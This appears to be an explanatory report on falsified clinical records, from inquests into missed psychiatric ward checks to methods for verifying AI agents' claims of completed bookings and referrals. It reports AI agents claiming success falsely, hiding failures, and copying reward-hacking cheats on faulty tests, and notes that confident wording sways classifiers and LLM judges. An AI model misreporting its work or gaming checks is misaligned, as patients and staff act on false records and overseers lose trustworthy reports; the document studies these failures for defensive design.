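Suppose an agent reports that a nurse counselled a patient about lithium, and a checking program marks the claim as confirmed because it finds "counselled on lithium" in the notes. That line may have come from a template, or from an AI scribe that recorded a question as advice. If the agent wrote both the note and the report, the program has only checked one of the agent's statements against another.

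A language model used to check medical notes may be especially likely to accept a false entry written in fluent, confident clinical prose. According to HIT Consultant (2026), Eyal Klang of Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, warns that today's models may accept a medical statement just because it sounds confident, even if it is plainly false.

Fox and colleagues cite a benchmark on which an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in hospital summaries. Such a checker is useful for catching a summary that departs from the record, but even a perfect one would pass the invented examination if the record itself contained it.

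A second source strongly supports the first only if it could have contradicted it. A laboratory result is good evidence that somebody took blood, because the laboratory needed a sample. A second note that repeats the first adds almost nothing, even if many clinicians have signed it. Counselling and examinations often leave no trace outside the note, which is why Berdahl's team argue in *Study design and ethical considerations related to using direct observation* (2020) that some studies of what doctors do should not rely on documentation alone.

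A service can test its agents as researchers have tested clinicians, by having people pose as patients. In *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback*, Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues (2020) used actors to check care and notes at 22 primary care practices in New Jersey and gave the practices feedback. Testing a text-based agent this way should be cheaper, because the tester can work from a desk, keep the full transcript and repeat the same case many times. For example, the tester could refuse to discuss the safety plan, end the conversation, and then check whether the agent wrote "safety plan reviewed" in its note.

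## Falsified safety checks on mental-health wards

Many false entries in medical notes are honest mistakes, but some staff on psychiatric wards have signed for safety checks they knew they hadn't made. Many wards have CCTV, so investigators can sometimes compare these signatures with the footage, minute by minute.

The checks are part of therapeutic observation, in which staff must see a patient at set intervals and sign each time. *Improving therapeutic engagement and observations on inpatient mental health wards* (Aurelio, Singh and colleagues, 2025) lists the four levels in British guidance. Staff check every 30 to 60 minutes under general observation and every 15 to 30 minutes under intermittent observation. At the other two levels, for patients at higher risk, one or two members of staff stay within eyesight or arm's length at all times. The practice is called "therapeutic" because staff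 are also supposed to use the contact to talk with the patient.

A check at night may take only seconds. In *Najib Naagi*, the coroner Hassell (2026) describes the rule on one secure ward in London. Once an hour, on the half hour, a member of staff had to look through the panel in the patient's bedroom door, make sure he was breathing, and record the check.

That signature is a claim that the check was done, and the person who signs is usually the only witness. The patient may be asleep, and a look through a panel leaves no trace for colleagues to find. If the box were empty, the next member of staff would have a reason to go and look.

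### Four inquests

In England, a coroner investigates sudden or unexplained deaths at a public hearing called an inquest, sometimes with a jury. If the evidence suggests that more people could die, the coroner must write to whoever could prevent those deaths.

Najib Naagi was 55 and had severe lung disease. A support worker recorded that she had seen him at 4.30, 5.30 and 6.30 on the morning of 3 January 2025. CCTV showed her looking through his door at 4.48 and 6.18, an hour and a half apart. Staff found him unresponsive at about 7.24, and he died the next day. Hassell concluded that he died of natural causes. The worker repeated the false times in her written statement and in court, and accepted that they were wrong only when Hassell pressed her.

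The hospital's lawyer pointed out that the worker had looked in again at 6.36, so the number of recorded checks was correct, but Hassell rejected this argument. The false times would have misled anyone trying to establish when Naagi was last well, and they also cast doubt on the worker's notes on other patients. An audit that only counted entries would have found three checks, all exactly on time.

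According to Healthcare Management's *NHS Trust admits inaccurate patient records after coroner's criticism*, staff used a pre-populated chart that didn't let them enter the exact time of a check, such as 4.48. That may explain some of the entries, but not why she repeated them under oath. The hospital has since changed the form to require exact times.

A false entry about Cerys Lupton-Jones, a 22-year-old student nurse, misled the next person on duty. The BBC's *Staff skipped checks and said a vulnerable young woman was safe* reports that staff at a Manchester unit were meant to check on her every 15 minutes. On 13 May 2022, she tried to end her life at about 14:35, and staff intervened. CCTV showed her going into a toilet at 14:54. The support worker responsible for her wrote that he had seen her in the corridor at 15:00, then went on his break.

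A colleague took over without a verbal handover. According to the notes, somebody had just seen Lupton-Jones, so the colleague checked on other patients first and began looking for her at 15:15. The colleague found Lupton-Jones at 15:19, 25 minutes after she had gone in. Lupton-Jones died five days later. The coroner concluded that neglect had contributed to her death and that the ward had a culture of falsifying records. The support worker admitted the false entry and said other staff had taught him to fill in the sheet this way.

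Henok Gebrsslasie, 23, died in a psychiatric intensive care unit in Coventry on 12 August 2021. The BBC's *Health workers falsified checks of man found dead*, written during the inquest, reports evidence that he should have been checked every 15 minutes but that nobody observed him from 14:00 to 17:00. The court heard that he died shortly after 14:00, so he was already dead at the time of any check recorded after 15:00.

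One healthcare assistant said she had missed her hour of checks because earlier ones overran and a patient asked her to go to the laundry. She then rewrote the sheet, and said she had a "habit" of doing so "to get out of a situation". The assistant assigned the next hour said he had taken patients out for cigarettes because he was the only staff member on the floor. He reported the missed checks to a nurse and said the nurse told him to fill them in afterwards, which the nurse denied.

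Louise Furlong, 19, was a patient at Highbury Hospital in Nottingham, where staff had to check on her every ten minutes. On 11 September 2022, a healthcare worker recorded six checks between 6 and 7 p.m. that nobody had made. Staff found her unresponsive at 7.09 p.m., 35 minutes after she was last seen alive. In February 2026, a jury concluded that the worker had unlawfully killed her through gross negligence, according to West Bridgford Wire's *Louise Furlong*. The jury found that the plan for ten-minute checks was appropriate but that staff hadn't carried it out.

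### Why staff sign for checks they missed

East London NHS Foundation Trust, a public body that runs 55 psychiatric wards, hired a consultant to study how its staff carry out checks. Carthey analysed 26 investigations into patients' deaths and held six workshops with ward staff for *Human factors analysis of therapeutic and physical health observations* (2024).

Staff said they often don't have enough time to do the checks. They have to find each patient, many of whom want to talk, and by the time they finish one round the next is due. Some staff did intermittent checks for five hours without a break. A worker carrying the emergency bleep might have to run to another incident, and in the rush nobody would take over the checks.

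Some entries were false even though someone had done the check. Staff sometimes left the clipboard in the office because they feared that a patient would use it as a weapon, and then filled in the sheet for several patients from memory. Others did a check for a busy colleague, who then signed for it because the signature had to match the day's list of duties.

Admitting a missed check also took longer than falsely ticking it off, which takes a second. Staff had to file a separate incident report for every 15-minute check they missed, and doing so could put them further behind with the next round.

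Nurses outside psychiatry have described the same habits. For *Manifestations and Potential Consequences of Information Distortion in Electronic Nursing Records*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 nurses at a hospital in the Chinese province of Zhejiang. One said that if she was busy and a critically ill patient seemed fine, she filled in the hourly readings based on those from other hours. Another entered the same position for every patient in rooms 9 to 16, "left side" at 10 o'clock and "right side" at 12.

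The nurses said fabrication was more common for patient education. With a dozen medicines to hand out, they checked the patient's identity and skipped the explanation, but the record still showed that they had given it. One nurse described marking blood transfusions as finished on her handheld device while the blood was still running. The rules specified a drip rate that the real infusion couldn't always keep to.

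Staff made some of these entries for reasons other than saving effort. One nurse said that staff exaggerated a patient's risk score so that a doctor would approve restraints the staff thought necessary, and another said that staff altered scores so that the hospital could charge more. Interviews with twelve volunteers from one hospital can't show how common these practices are, and Wang and colleagues did not check the interviews against the records or the care itself. Nurses also had reason to play down their own conduct, so the practices may be worse than they described.

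Payment audits can lead staff to falsify records routinely. From 2014, a scheme in Burkina Faso paid clinics a fee for each service and a bonus for quality. *An Exploration of the Unintended Consequences of Performance-Based Financing* (Turcotte-Tremblay, Gali Gali and Ridde, 2020) draws on 101 interviews and 258 observation sessions at six clinics, where the lead researcher lived during the main fieldwork. It found that staff at all six altered registers before audits.

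Incomplete registers scored zero, so staff made up the missing entries. A birth attendant filled in charts that should have guided care during labour, including one for a birth that took place while she was at a wedding in another city. A midwife said she had nearly cried when auditors gave 30 of her charts a zero because she had measured blood pressure every two hours instead of every four. She had scored 100% ever since, and the researchers repeatedly saw her falsifying records.

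The auditors checked the clinics' totals by recounting the entries in the same registers. They caught arithmetic errors but often missed invented patients. When the auditors learned to look for signs such as a whole page written in the same pen, staff changed how they falsified the pages.

One check worked better because it used evidence other than the clinics' own reports. Managers compared the number of HIV tests clinics reported with the stock of chemicals needed to run them, and the numbers didn't match. Auditors then began checking each clinic's chemical use, and the number of reported tests fell. The scheme also cut the fee for each test, so the stricter check explains only part of the fall.

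### Nobody knows how common it is

Most of what is known about falsified checks in England comes from investigations of patients' deaths. Mahamoud Ali, a patient in east London, died in August 2020, and the inquest heard that staff had missed his 15-minute checks. In its *Regulation 28 Response* (2024), East London NHS Foundation Trust acknowledged evidence that a member of staff had falsified three observation entries. The trust also told the coroner, Naqshbandi, of 11 later deaths in which staff might have recorded checks they hadn't made (*Mahamoud Ali*, 2024).

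East London NHS Foundation Trust (2026) has since explained how it arrived at 11. A member of its legal team reviewed the inquests, excluded deaths outside hospital, and counted every case in which the internal investigation had found that records were falsified or might have been. The count therefore leaves out every false entry for a patient who survived, and any that an investigator missed. It may also include honest mistakes. The trust has referred 12 members of staff to the nursing regulator over falsified observation records since 2022.

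According to the Hackney Gazette, the trust's chief medical officer later reported a 13th possible case and said it was unclear whether the trust had more falsification than others or was better at finding it. A count of detected cases can't show which is true, because a hospital that never compares its sheets with CCTV will have few known cases.

Routine audits don't help much either. Aurelio and colleagues report that the share of intermittent checks completed on the trust's wards rose from 96.39% to 98.25% during an improvement programme. For a patient due a check every 15 minutes, or 96 a day, missed checks would fall from about three and a half a day to fewer than two. But these figures come from the observation records, so a false entry counts as a completed check. They are also hard to reconcile with the rounds that staff described to Carthey, who warns that such audits measure only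 the paperwork.

A hospital could better estimate how often checks are falsified by comparing a random sample of recorded checks with CCTV, including checks on patients who came to no harm. The estimate would cover only checks that a camera could see, but it wouldn't be limited to cases in which a patient died.

### Adding evidence that staff did not write

CCTV exposed the false entries in the Naagi and Lupton-Jones cases. It also exposed a poor check in a case described in Potter's *Prevention of future deaths report* (2025). A staff member who was supposed to keep a patient within eyesight sat with their back to the patient's door, using a phone, and first told the court that they could see the patient. Potter found that the trust's audits of written records gave little or no reassurance.

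A corridor camera can show that a worker stopped at a door, but not whether the worker noticed that the patient was breathing. In these cases, the footage was also compared with the records too late to help the patient. Regular review would deter false entries better, but somebody has to watch the footage. The East London trust has looked for ways to detect falsification without relying on CCTV.

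An electronic tag is easier to check. The worker scans a code by the door, and the software records the time. The Newham unit of the East London trust tried QR codes as one of 25 ideas in the improvement programme. Staff and patients later voted for three ideas to extend to all wards, and the codes were not among them. Aurelio and colleagues give no separate results for the codes, so it is unclear whether they reduced false entries.

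A scan would show that a device was at a door at a certain time, which would have exposed the 4.30 entry for Naagi. It would not show that anyone looked through the panel, and someone could fake it by photographing the code and scanning the picture in the office. It may not show who was there either, since a nurse in Zhejiang said she had sometimes used a handheld device all day under a colleague's login.

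Room sensors can measure a patient's condition directly. One product, Oxevision, uses a camera to monitor patients and measure their vital signs. *The use and impact of surveillance-based technology initiatives*, a systematic review, lists a small trial of Oxevision in a women's psychiatric intensive care unit in London that surveyed 12 patients and six carers. The trial aimed to make accurate vital signs available more often and to explore how people experienced the technology. It wasn't designed to find out whether staff made the checks they signed for. The review also lists a study based on data from five hospital trusts, but that was an economic analysis.

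The privacy objection is serious, especially in bedrooms. Many of these patients are held in hospital under a legal order, and some already fear being watched. The Mental Elf's *Who's got the obs sheets?* extends the objection to the checks themselves, describing them as arguably closer to surveillance than to care and as increasingly involving "unproven or harmful technologies". A hospital that wants to know only whether staff came to the door could use a sensor that detects staff badges and doesn't record the patient.

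Better proof that a check happened can also make the check worse. Carthey found that the observation sheet, with its codes for each patient's whereabouts, already encouraged staff to locate patients instead of talking with them. If managers count scans, staff have another reason to scan and walk on. A patient who says "I'm fine" in a flat voice may need ten minutes of conversation, which will make the next three scans late.

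The East London trust's remedy, the "board relay", relies on people. A worker keeps the clipboard until the next one arrives, then describes how each patient has been, and both sign for the handover. A second person therefore knows who is responsible, but not whether the previous hour's checks took place. The relay reduced missed observations on several kinds of ward, according to *Multidisciplinary approach to reducing falls for people with dementia*, but staff on a dementia ward gave it up because they needed both hands free to help patients.

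Physical violence fell by 23% over the whole programme, which included the relay, staff posted in set zones of the ward, and more activities for patients. Violence figures don't come from the observation sheets, so they are better evidence of improvement on the wards than the completion rate is. However, there was no comparison group, and less violence doesn't prove that staff made every check they signed for.

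### What carries over to AI agents

An AI agent that records "went through the safety plan" or "checked at 3 a.m., patient asleep" is in much the same position as a ward worker recording a bedroom check. Reminders are a weak remedy for people, and probably for agents too. Of the 177 recommendations in the investigations that Carthey read, 43 were for staff to comply with a policy, and only two were to redesign the work. The agents that Guo and colleagues tested still hid many failures after being told to report them.

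The design of the form matters for both, as Naagi's chart and the fixed answer formats in Guo and colleagues' tests show. An agent's record should therefore let it enter "not done", "done late" and "could not tell" as easily as "done".

The Burkina Faso audits are a warning to anyone who buys or trains an agent. If a hospital pays for each completed entry, or a developer rewards complete records, the easiest way for an agent to score well is to fill in the record without doing the work. A second program that checks the agent's records only for blank fields would repeat the auditors' mistake. It needs to check something that, like the chemical stock in Burkina Faso, changes only if the work takes place.

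Other causes of falsified checks don't apply to AI agents. An agent doesn't get tired after five hours of checks, and it can't lose its job or its registration, so shorter shifts and a blame-free culture won't make its reports more accurate. Agents do skip parts of long, tedious jobs, as the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues showed, but fixing that means changing their training and the software around them.

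The support worker's admission in the Naagi case was informative because she knew where she had been and had reasons not to admit it. An agent's retraction when questioned, like the one ChatGPT gave Shamblin, is much weaker evidence.

### When staff let software fill in the checks

Software can also produce a false entry that a member of staff then signs, which falls between falsification by a person and falsification by an agent. Winbourne Charles died by suicide in an east London hospital in April 2021. The BBC's *Under-fire NHS trust recorded patient ate breakfast three days after he died* reports that staff appeared to have cut and pasted his observation records, including three entries made after his death. The coroner found that neglect had contributed to his death.

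Copying let staff produce a plausible record of a check without thinking about the patient. The Zhejiang nurses described a milder version, in which some colleagues copied assessment forms for all their patients before the round, then visited the patients and corrected the forms. If an emergency interrupts the round, the uncorrected forms stay in the record and look finished.

Wang and colleagues suggest that AI scribes might reduce false entries. A scribe could help with patient education, because it would pick up whether the nurse explained the medicine. It can't help with a look through a door panel, which makes no sound. If it drafted "asleep, breathing normally" from the pattern of earlier nights, it would be doing what tired staff do when they fill in the sheet from memory.

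The mixed case is harder to judge when the room has a sensor. If the sensor detects breathing at 3 a.m., an agent may draft "patient checked, asleep", and a nurse may approve all the night's entries with one click at the end of the shift. The patient probably was asleep and breathing, but nobody went to the door, and a person might have noticed something the sensor doesn't measure. The hospital can keep the record accurate by having the agent write "sensor detected breathing at 3.00" and leave the staff-check box empty until someone has looked.

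## Checking a claim against the system of record

Many of an AI agent's actions change a database that the agent doesn't control, unlike a ward worker's bedroom check, which may leave no evidence except a signature. If a ward's agent writes to a patient that it has booked an appointment for Tuesday at 10, a program can check the clinic's appointment book before the patient reads the message.

### The procedure

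The check takes place after the agent has drafted its message and before the patient sees it.

1. Hold the draft and extract every completion claim. "I have referred you to the community team and booked you for Tuesday at 10" contains two.
2. Look up the postcondition for each claim, which is the fact that must be true in the system of record if the action took place. The clinic writes these in advance, one for each kind of action its agent can take.
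3. Take the patient's identity from the login or the ward's patient list, never from the agent.
4. Query the system of record with a separate program that has its own login, so that the agent can't write the query or alter the reply.
5. Compare the result with the postcondition: the patient, the action, the code for the service, the time, the status and the number of matching records.
6. Assign a claim status.
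7. Have software write the sentence about the action, using a fixed template and values from the record.

| Claim status | What the query found | What the patient could read |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Exactly one matching record, in force | "You have an appointment on Tuesday 8 December at 10:00." |
| Pending | A record or request exists, but a step is still open | "Your referral is waiting for a doctor's signature. We have not sent it yet." |
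| Contradicted | A complete search found no match, or the record differs from the claim | "We have not booked your appointment. Please ring the clinic." |
| Unverifiable | The query failed, or no database holds the fact | "We could not check whether your booking went through." |

A claim that the extraction step misses will reach the patient unchecked. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) extracts claims with fixed rules and stores each one's exact position in the agent's answer. The check fails if the stored claim differs from the words at that position. A clinic could also require the agent to list its actions in a form, so that the checker doesn't have to search its prose for claims.

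The last step matters because a model can spoil a correct check by misreporting the result. An agent outside medicine once rebooked a passenger correctly and then told him the wrong departure time. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) call the remedy a response template. After a cancellation, the customer sees a predefined summary instead of the model's own text. They count "do not make things up" among the rules that ordinary software can't enforce on a model. A template avoids the problem in the sentence that reports the action, but the model could still write "You're all set!" next to a notice that the referral is unsigned, so the clinic has to restrict the rest of the message too.

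Some search results don't fit a single status. Cuturrufo and colleagues use "conflicting evidence" for a chart in which one record supports a claim and another refutes it. If the clinic's server returns both a booked and a cancelled appointment for the same slot, the program should pass the case to staff rather than choose between them.

Fixed rules are also safer than a language model for comparing a claim with the record. In the tests by Cuturrufo and colleagues, the hint about finished visits raised the model's overall score but made it worse at recognising when a chart held too little evidence. In those cases, its agreement with the correct label fell from 49.2% to 29.3%.

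### The referral and the appointment in FHIR

FHIR calls a referral a ServiceRequest. Suppose the ward's server holds the patient under the number 4711. The ward agent creates the referral with a request like this one, shortened here:

```
POST /ServiceRequest
{
  "resourceType": "ServiceRequest",
  "status": "draft",
  "intent": "order",
  "code": { "text": "Referral to community mental health team" },
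  "subject": { "reference": "Patient/4711" }
}
```

The server replies:

```
201 Created
Location: /ServiceRequest/8802/_history/1
```

The code 201 means success, and the second line gives the record's number (8802) and version (1). An agent that took this as proof of the referral would tell the patient, "I have referred you."

A 201 reply doesn't prove that the server created a new record or saved everything the agent sent. Under the rules of HL7, the organisation that publishes FHIR, a server may return 201 after matching the request to an existing record instead of creating one, so the "new" referral could be one from last year. The *Implementation Guide* from athenahealth, an American EHR supplier, warns that the company's server accepts requests containing fields it doesn't support and can still return 201, so the saved record may lack some of the submitted information.

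So the checking program reads the record back under its own login:

```
GET /ServiceRequest/8802
```

The record has the right patient and the right service, but its status is still "draft". HL7's *RequestStatus* defines a draft as a request that is "not yet complete or ready for action", and an active request as one that is "in force and ready to be acted upon". The claim is therefore pending. When a doctor signs the referral, the EHR changes the status to "active", and the program can confirm that an active referral exists. Only the community team can confirm whether it has seen the referral.

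A program that checked only whether a record existed would make other mistakes too. It would accept a referral that was on hold, revoked or marked "entered in error" (meaning it should never have existed), because each of these is still a record with the right patient's number on it.

The appointment is in the clinic's database, which may hold the same patient under a different number, say 932. The program has to match the two through an identifier that both servers share, such as a national health number. It then asks for all of the patient's appointments that day:

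```
GET /Appointment?patient=932&date=2026-12-08
```

A search works better here than reading one record by its number, because it also reveals duplicates. The result should contain exactly one appointment at 10:00 local time, with the status "booked", not "proposed" or "cancelled". The program has to convert the time if the server stores it in another time zone. It also has to read every page of the result, because the server can split a long list and the booking may be on a later page.

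If the program looks up a record by number and finds nothing, the error code can help explain why. Under HL7's rules, a server returns 410 for a deleted record and 404 for an unknown one. A 410 therefore tells staff that the agent probably did make the booking and somebody removed it. Servers that don't track deletions return 404 in both cases.

### Where the check goes wrong

Suppose the clinic saves the appointment but the connection drops before the server's reply arrives. The agent sees an error and reports that the booking failed, so the patient calls the clinic and books a second appointment. To catch this, the program has to check reports of failure as well as success.

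The agent may instead retry the request and create a duplicate record itself. A duplicate appointment is a nuisance, but a duplicate medication order could double a dose. FHIR offers a safeguard called a conditional create, in which the request includes search terms that identify the record, such as a unique reference number. If the server finds no match, it creates the record. If it finds one, it leaves that record unchanged and returns status 200, and if it finds several, it rejects the request with status 412. HL7 still classes this feature as trial use and doesn't expect every server to support it. Without it, the agent's software has to search before each retry, and this can still produce a duplicate if the first request reaches the server after the search.

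Queues cause the opposite error. Some servers accept a request at once but process it later, so a query two seconds afterwards finds nothing and the program wrongly marks the claim as contradicted. *ADF-EA* (2026), a design for supervising agents that operate devices, allows an agent to claim completion only if current evidence covers every goal, no obligation is open, and no action still in progress could undo the result. A clinic could similarly keep a queued booking at "pending", repeat the query until a deadline, and then alert staff.

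The comparison can miss a mistake about who the patient is. Suppose two patients on the ward are called J. Smith and the agent opens the wrong chart. If the program takes the patient's number from the agent's tool call, every field will match, because the appointment exists for the other J. Smith. The program therefore has to take the patient's identity from the login or the ward list.

The record can also be wrong even when every field the program compares is correct, because a postcondition covers only what somebody thought to include. For example, the referral may be active, for the right patient and to the right team, while its free-text reason leaves out last month's suicide attempt. A clinic can add structured fields such as urgency, but somebody still has to compare the free text with the chart.

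Finally, a confirmation can go out of date. If a check on Saturday correctly confirms a Tuesday appointment but the clinic cancels it on Monday afternoon, the patient still makes a wasted journey. ADF-EA keeps old confirmations as history but stops counting them as current once something invalidates them. A booking service could do this by repeating the query before it sends a reminder.

### What other checks prove and cost

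Querying the system of record is one of several ways to check an agent's report. Some others use the agent's runtime, the software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls.

| Way to check | What a pass shows | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's own reply | Some software accepted a request | None | Drafts, old records and later cancellations |
| Receipt signed by the runtime | The call took place and returned this result | Milliseconds per message | Wrong data from the tool |
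| Receipt signed by the receiving service | The service handled the call | The service has to adopt the scheme | Later changes, or a dishonest service |
| Independent query | The record exists now, with these values | Read access and a query for each claim | Actions without a record, and content outside the postcondition |
| Rules enforced before a write | The action broke none of the written rules | Writing the rules, and valid work they block | Whether the server saved the action |
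| Certificate before the agent may stop | The log supports every required claim | About one more turn of the model | Errors in the log itself |
| Classifier trained on transcripts | The run doesn't resemble known false successes | Labelled examples | New kinds of failure |
| LLM judge | A model saw no problem | Seconds per run | Confident false claims |
| Second agent | Another agent raised no objection | Running another agent | Errors that both agents share |

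Only the independent query reads the appointment book itself. It may also be easier to arrange than the agent's own access, because a checking program only has to read. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) reports that EHR suppliers broadly standardise read access but tightly restrict write access, which they often negotiate contract by contract.

Classifiers and LLM judges are more useful where the clinic can't query the database, such as when another organisation owns it. In the customer-service tests in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, a classifier took 1.19 milliseconds per transcript and a judge took about four seconds. Staff who reviewed the 5% of runs that the classifier rated most suspicious would have found 51% of the false successes. Reviewing the top 20% would have raised this to 89%, but about seven in ten of the flagged runs would have been false alarms.

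Classifiers and judges are both sensitive to style. When Advani rewrote the closing messages of honest failures to sound confident, their verdicts changed in roughly 20 to 25% of cases. Advani recommends using classifiers to decide which runs people should look at first, and checking the system's state directly where the stakes are high.

### Signed receipts

Signed receipts let a checker tell whether a tool call took place without trusting the model's account. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the model only requests a call and the runtime carries it out. The runtime then writes a receipt with the tool's name, the time, the number of results and a few key facts. It also adds hashes (short codes that change if the text changes) of the request and the reply. It signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees, so if the model cites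 a call that never happened, there is no valid receipt for it.

Basu tested the system on 1,800 artificial scenarios, two-thirds of which contained a planted error. It caught 94.2% of invented tool calls and 91.3% of false statements that a search had found nothing. It wrongly flagged 4% of the correct scenarios and added less than 15 milliseconds per response. Errors that agents make on their own may be harder to spot than planted ones.

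A receipt supports a claim only if it is for the right kind of call. The agents in AppWorld that looked at payments and then declared success would have collected a valid receipt for every lookup. A checker has to reject a receipt for a search for free slots as support for "I have booked you". Similarly, a signed "201 Created" for a draft referral doesn't show that the referral was sent. Even a receipt for the booking call shows only what the tool returned, and Basu's system can't catch a tool that returns wrong data.

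The company that runs the agent also holds the key used to sign these receipts. The receipts can therefore reveal a model's mistakes, but not deception by the company or by an intruder who controls its servers. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service that receives the agent's call sign the receipt instead. The clinic's booking server would sign a receipt of the call, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log.

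Figuera acknowledges that services currently have no reason to issue such receipts, and that a service could collude with the company running the agent. If the agent never calls the service, no receipt exists. This is a serious gap for anyone looking for hidden actions, but less serious for anyone checking whether an agent did what it claimed. If every clinic issued receipts, a missing receipt would be a reason to doubt an agent that said "I have booked you."

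Receipts could also help when one agent reports to another, such as when a patient's agent deals with a clinic's agent. *PCM* (2026) specifies messages that carry evidence for their claims. In one of its test cases, an agent says some software passed its tests and offers only its own report as evidence. The receiving side accepts the message but labels the claim "unproven". A clinic could do the same when a patient's agent says "my user has already been referred" and offers no other evidence.

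### Rules before a write and certificates before a stop

Some checks run before an agent acts. With policy-as-code, a hospital writes its rules as a program that examines each tool call and blocks any that break a rule. Such a program can stop an agent from changing another patient's record or ordering a drug without a dose.

Hong and colleagues examined the rules for agents in three benchmarks and judged that ordinary software could enforce 74% of them, mostly with simple checks. For MedAgentBench's medical-record agent, they judged 34 of 57 rules enforceable, although language models had written those rules for the study. When the rules were only in the agents' instructions, agents broke enforceable ones in 20 to 78% of tasks. Enforcing them in software eliminated a large class of these violations, and agents completed at least as many tasks as before. A blocked agent receives an error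 message and can try something else.

Rules can also block too much. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used language models to translate the same medical policy into code, then replayed recorded MedAgentBench runs through it. Their rules blocked 85 of the 86 ordinary runs in which an agent tried to write something, even though those agents were already working under Hong and colleagues' safeguards. Mondl and colleagues present this as broader coverage of the policy.

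But a program that blocked every write would score even higher. Two of the rules require the agent to restate the patient's details and get confirmation before each write, and MedAgentBench has no user to confirm them. The study measured how much the rules blocked but not how much useful work they allowed, so it can't show whether a hospital could work under them. Mondl and colleagues themselves warn that developers may switch off protection that is too strict.

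Blocking a bad write doesn't show that the server saved a good one, so a hospital also needs to check the result. ClinGuard, from a team mostly at Duke University, does both. It treats a referral as a transaction that stays open until defined conditions are met, and it doesn't accept text as evidence of completion. High-risk orders remain drafts until a clinician signs them.

Wu and colleagues planted five kinds of fault in proposed transactions, including reporting partial work as complete. On artificial patient data, ClinGuard caught 99 to 100% of cases of this fault and three of the others. Its checks typically added about a tenth of a second to transactions that took around 25 seconds. No transaction in the tests reached approval, partly because the patient data lacked required forms, so the tests don't show whether ClinGuard lets sound work through. Nobody has yet used it in live care,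 but a trial at Duke is planned.

A hospital can also control when an agent may declare itself finished. Wang and colleagues, who found agents' progress reports unreliable at some stages of a task, conclude that software shouldn't decide whether to continue on those reports alone. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, requires a certificate instead. A trusted list states what the finished answer must contain, and the agent has to link each item to an entry in the log. A program then checks that:

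- the certificate belongs to this task and this log
- no required item is missing
- each log entry exists, records a success, and concerns the right subject and dates
- any calculation gives the same result when the program repeats it

If anything fails, the agent has to carry on.

Checking the record against a list of what every discharge requires can catch omissions that checking claims alone would miss. If a ward agent books the appointment but never makes or mentions the referral, its message contains no false claim, but the check would still show that the referral is missing.

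Liu gave the program 288 snapshots of tasks with a planted fault, and it accepted none as complete. An existing completion checker accepted 252. In a second test, agents started from unfinished work and could continue. None of 66 runs under the certificate rule stopped too early without support, compared with 40 of 66 under the existing software. With the certificate rule, agents also completed slightly more tasks with full support, 97 of 132 compared with 92. The rule added an average of 0.9 turns, 2.3 seconds and a quarter of a cent per run.

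The perfect score partly reflects the design, since Liu chose most of the faults to match what the program checks. The tasks also involved finding and calculating information, not creating bookings or orders. Liu states that a certificate shows only what the log supports, not whether the log is true or the action had any effect outside it. For a booking, the certificate should therefore require a log entry from the independent query.

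### A second agent as checker

A hospital might ask another agent to check the first one's work. If the second agent queries the appointment book itself, it is carrying out the procedure above, but with a less predictable program. If it only reads what the first agent wrote, it is an LLM judge. Agents that share a record can also influence each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents.

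The agents worked on programming problems that each had one faulty test. Correct code failed that test, and agents could pass it only by using a trick their instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a file of their teammates' code, with each piece marked as accepted or rejected. After seeing a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

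Vaid then added an AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the file, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated as well. When the file included a line noting that an audit had reversed a mistaken approval, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell only from 96% to 68%.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours without any labels. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. In small teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning from an honest agent, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

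The results depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may change with the setting.

All the tasks were programming problems that agents couldn't pass honestly, whereas a booking agent can usually make the booking. The closest clinical equivalent is probably a discharge form that the software won't accept unless the box "safety plan reviewed" is ticked. An agent that reads earlier forms would see that others ticked the box and that the software accepted their forms.

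A hospital can take simple precautions before anyone repeats the study with clinical work. It can have the checker send its verdict to staff and keep rejected reports out of the files that other agents read, and it can start a fresh agent for each patient. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. Among fresh agents that took over with only written notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% among agents that had started with an empty file.

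### Claims that leave no trace

A query cannot confirm an agent's claim that it explained the side effects, because the only entry it could find is a note that the agent may have written itself. The claim's status is therefore "unverifiable", and connecting more databases would not change that.

A recording can support part of such a claim. For a text-based agent, the messaging server can keep a copy of the conversation that the agent can't access. Software can then link the note to the passage where the agent discussed side effects, and a reviewer can see whether the agent mentioned the signs of lithium poisoning. For conversations by phone or at the bedside, the service would need an audio recording, which some patients will refuse.

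The notes should reflect the evidence for the agent's claim. If the conversation was recorded, the software could write, "Agent described side effects of lithium at 14:05; transcript attached; understanding not assessed." If it wasn't, the software could write, "Agent reports explaining side effects; not verified." The words "not verified" give the next nurse a reason to ask the patient, whereas "side effects explained" alone would suggest that nobody needs to.

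The agent shouldn't choose the label itself. Basu's system prompts the model to mark each claim as a direct result, an inference or a statement without evidence, but models did this in only about 85 to 92% of responses. The system treats unmarked responses as having no evidence. A clinic's software should do the same, and it should store the label in a separate field next to the sentence, because a clinician who copies the note a week later may well delete the words "not verified".

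## Confirming that an action reached the person it was meant for

A query can confirm that an active referral to the community team exists, but only a response from the team can confirm that someone there has read it.

A closed loop is a process that counts as finished only when the sender has received the recipient's response. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Closing the Loop* (2017), a guide by a panel of American clinicians, patient advocates and software suppliers, applies the idea to referrals. The panel recommended making somebody accountable for each step and using software to track every referral until it is closed.

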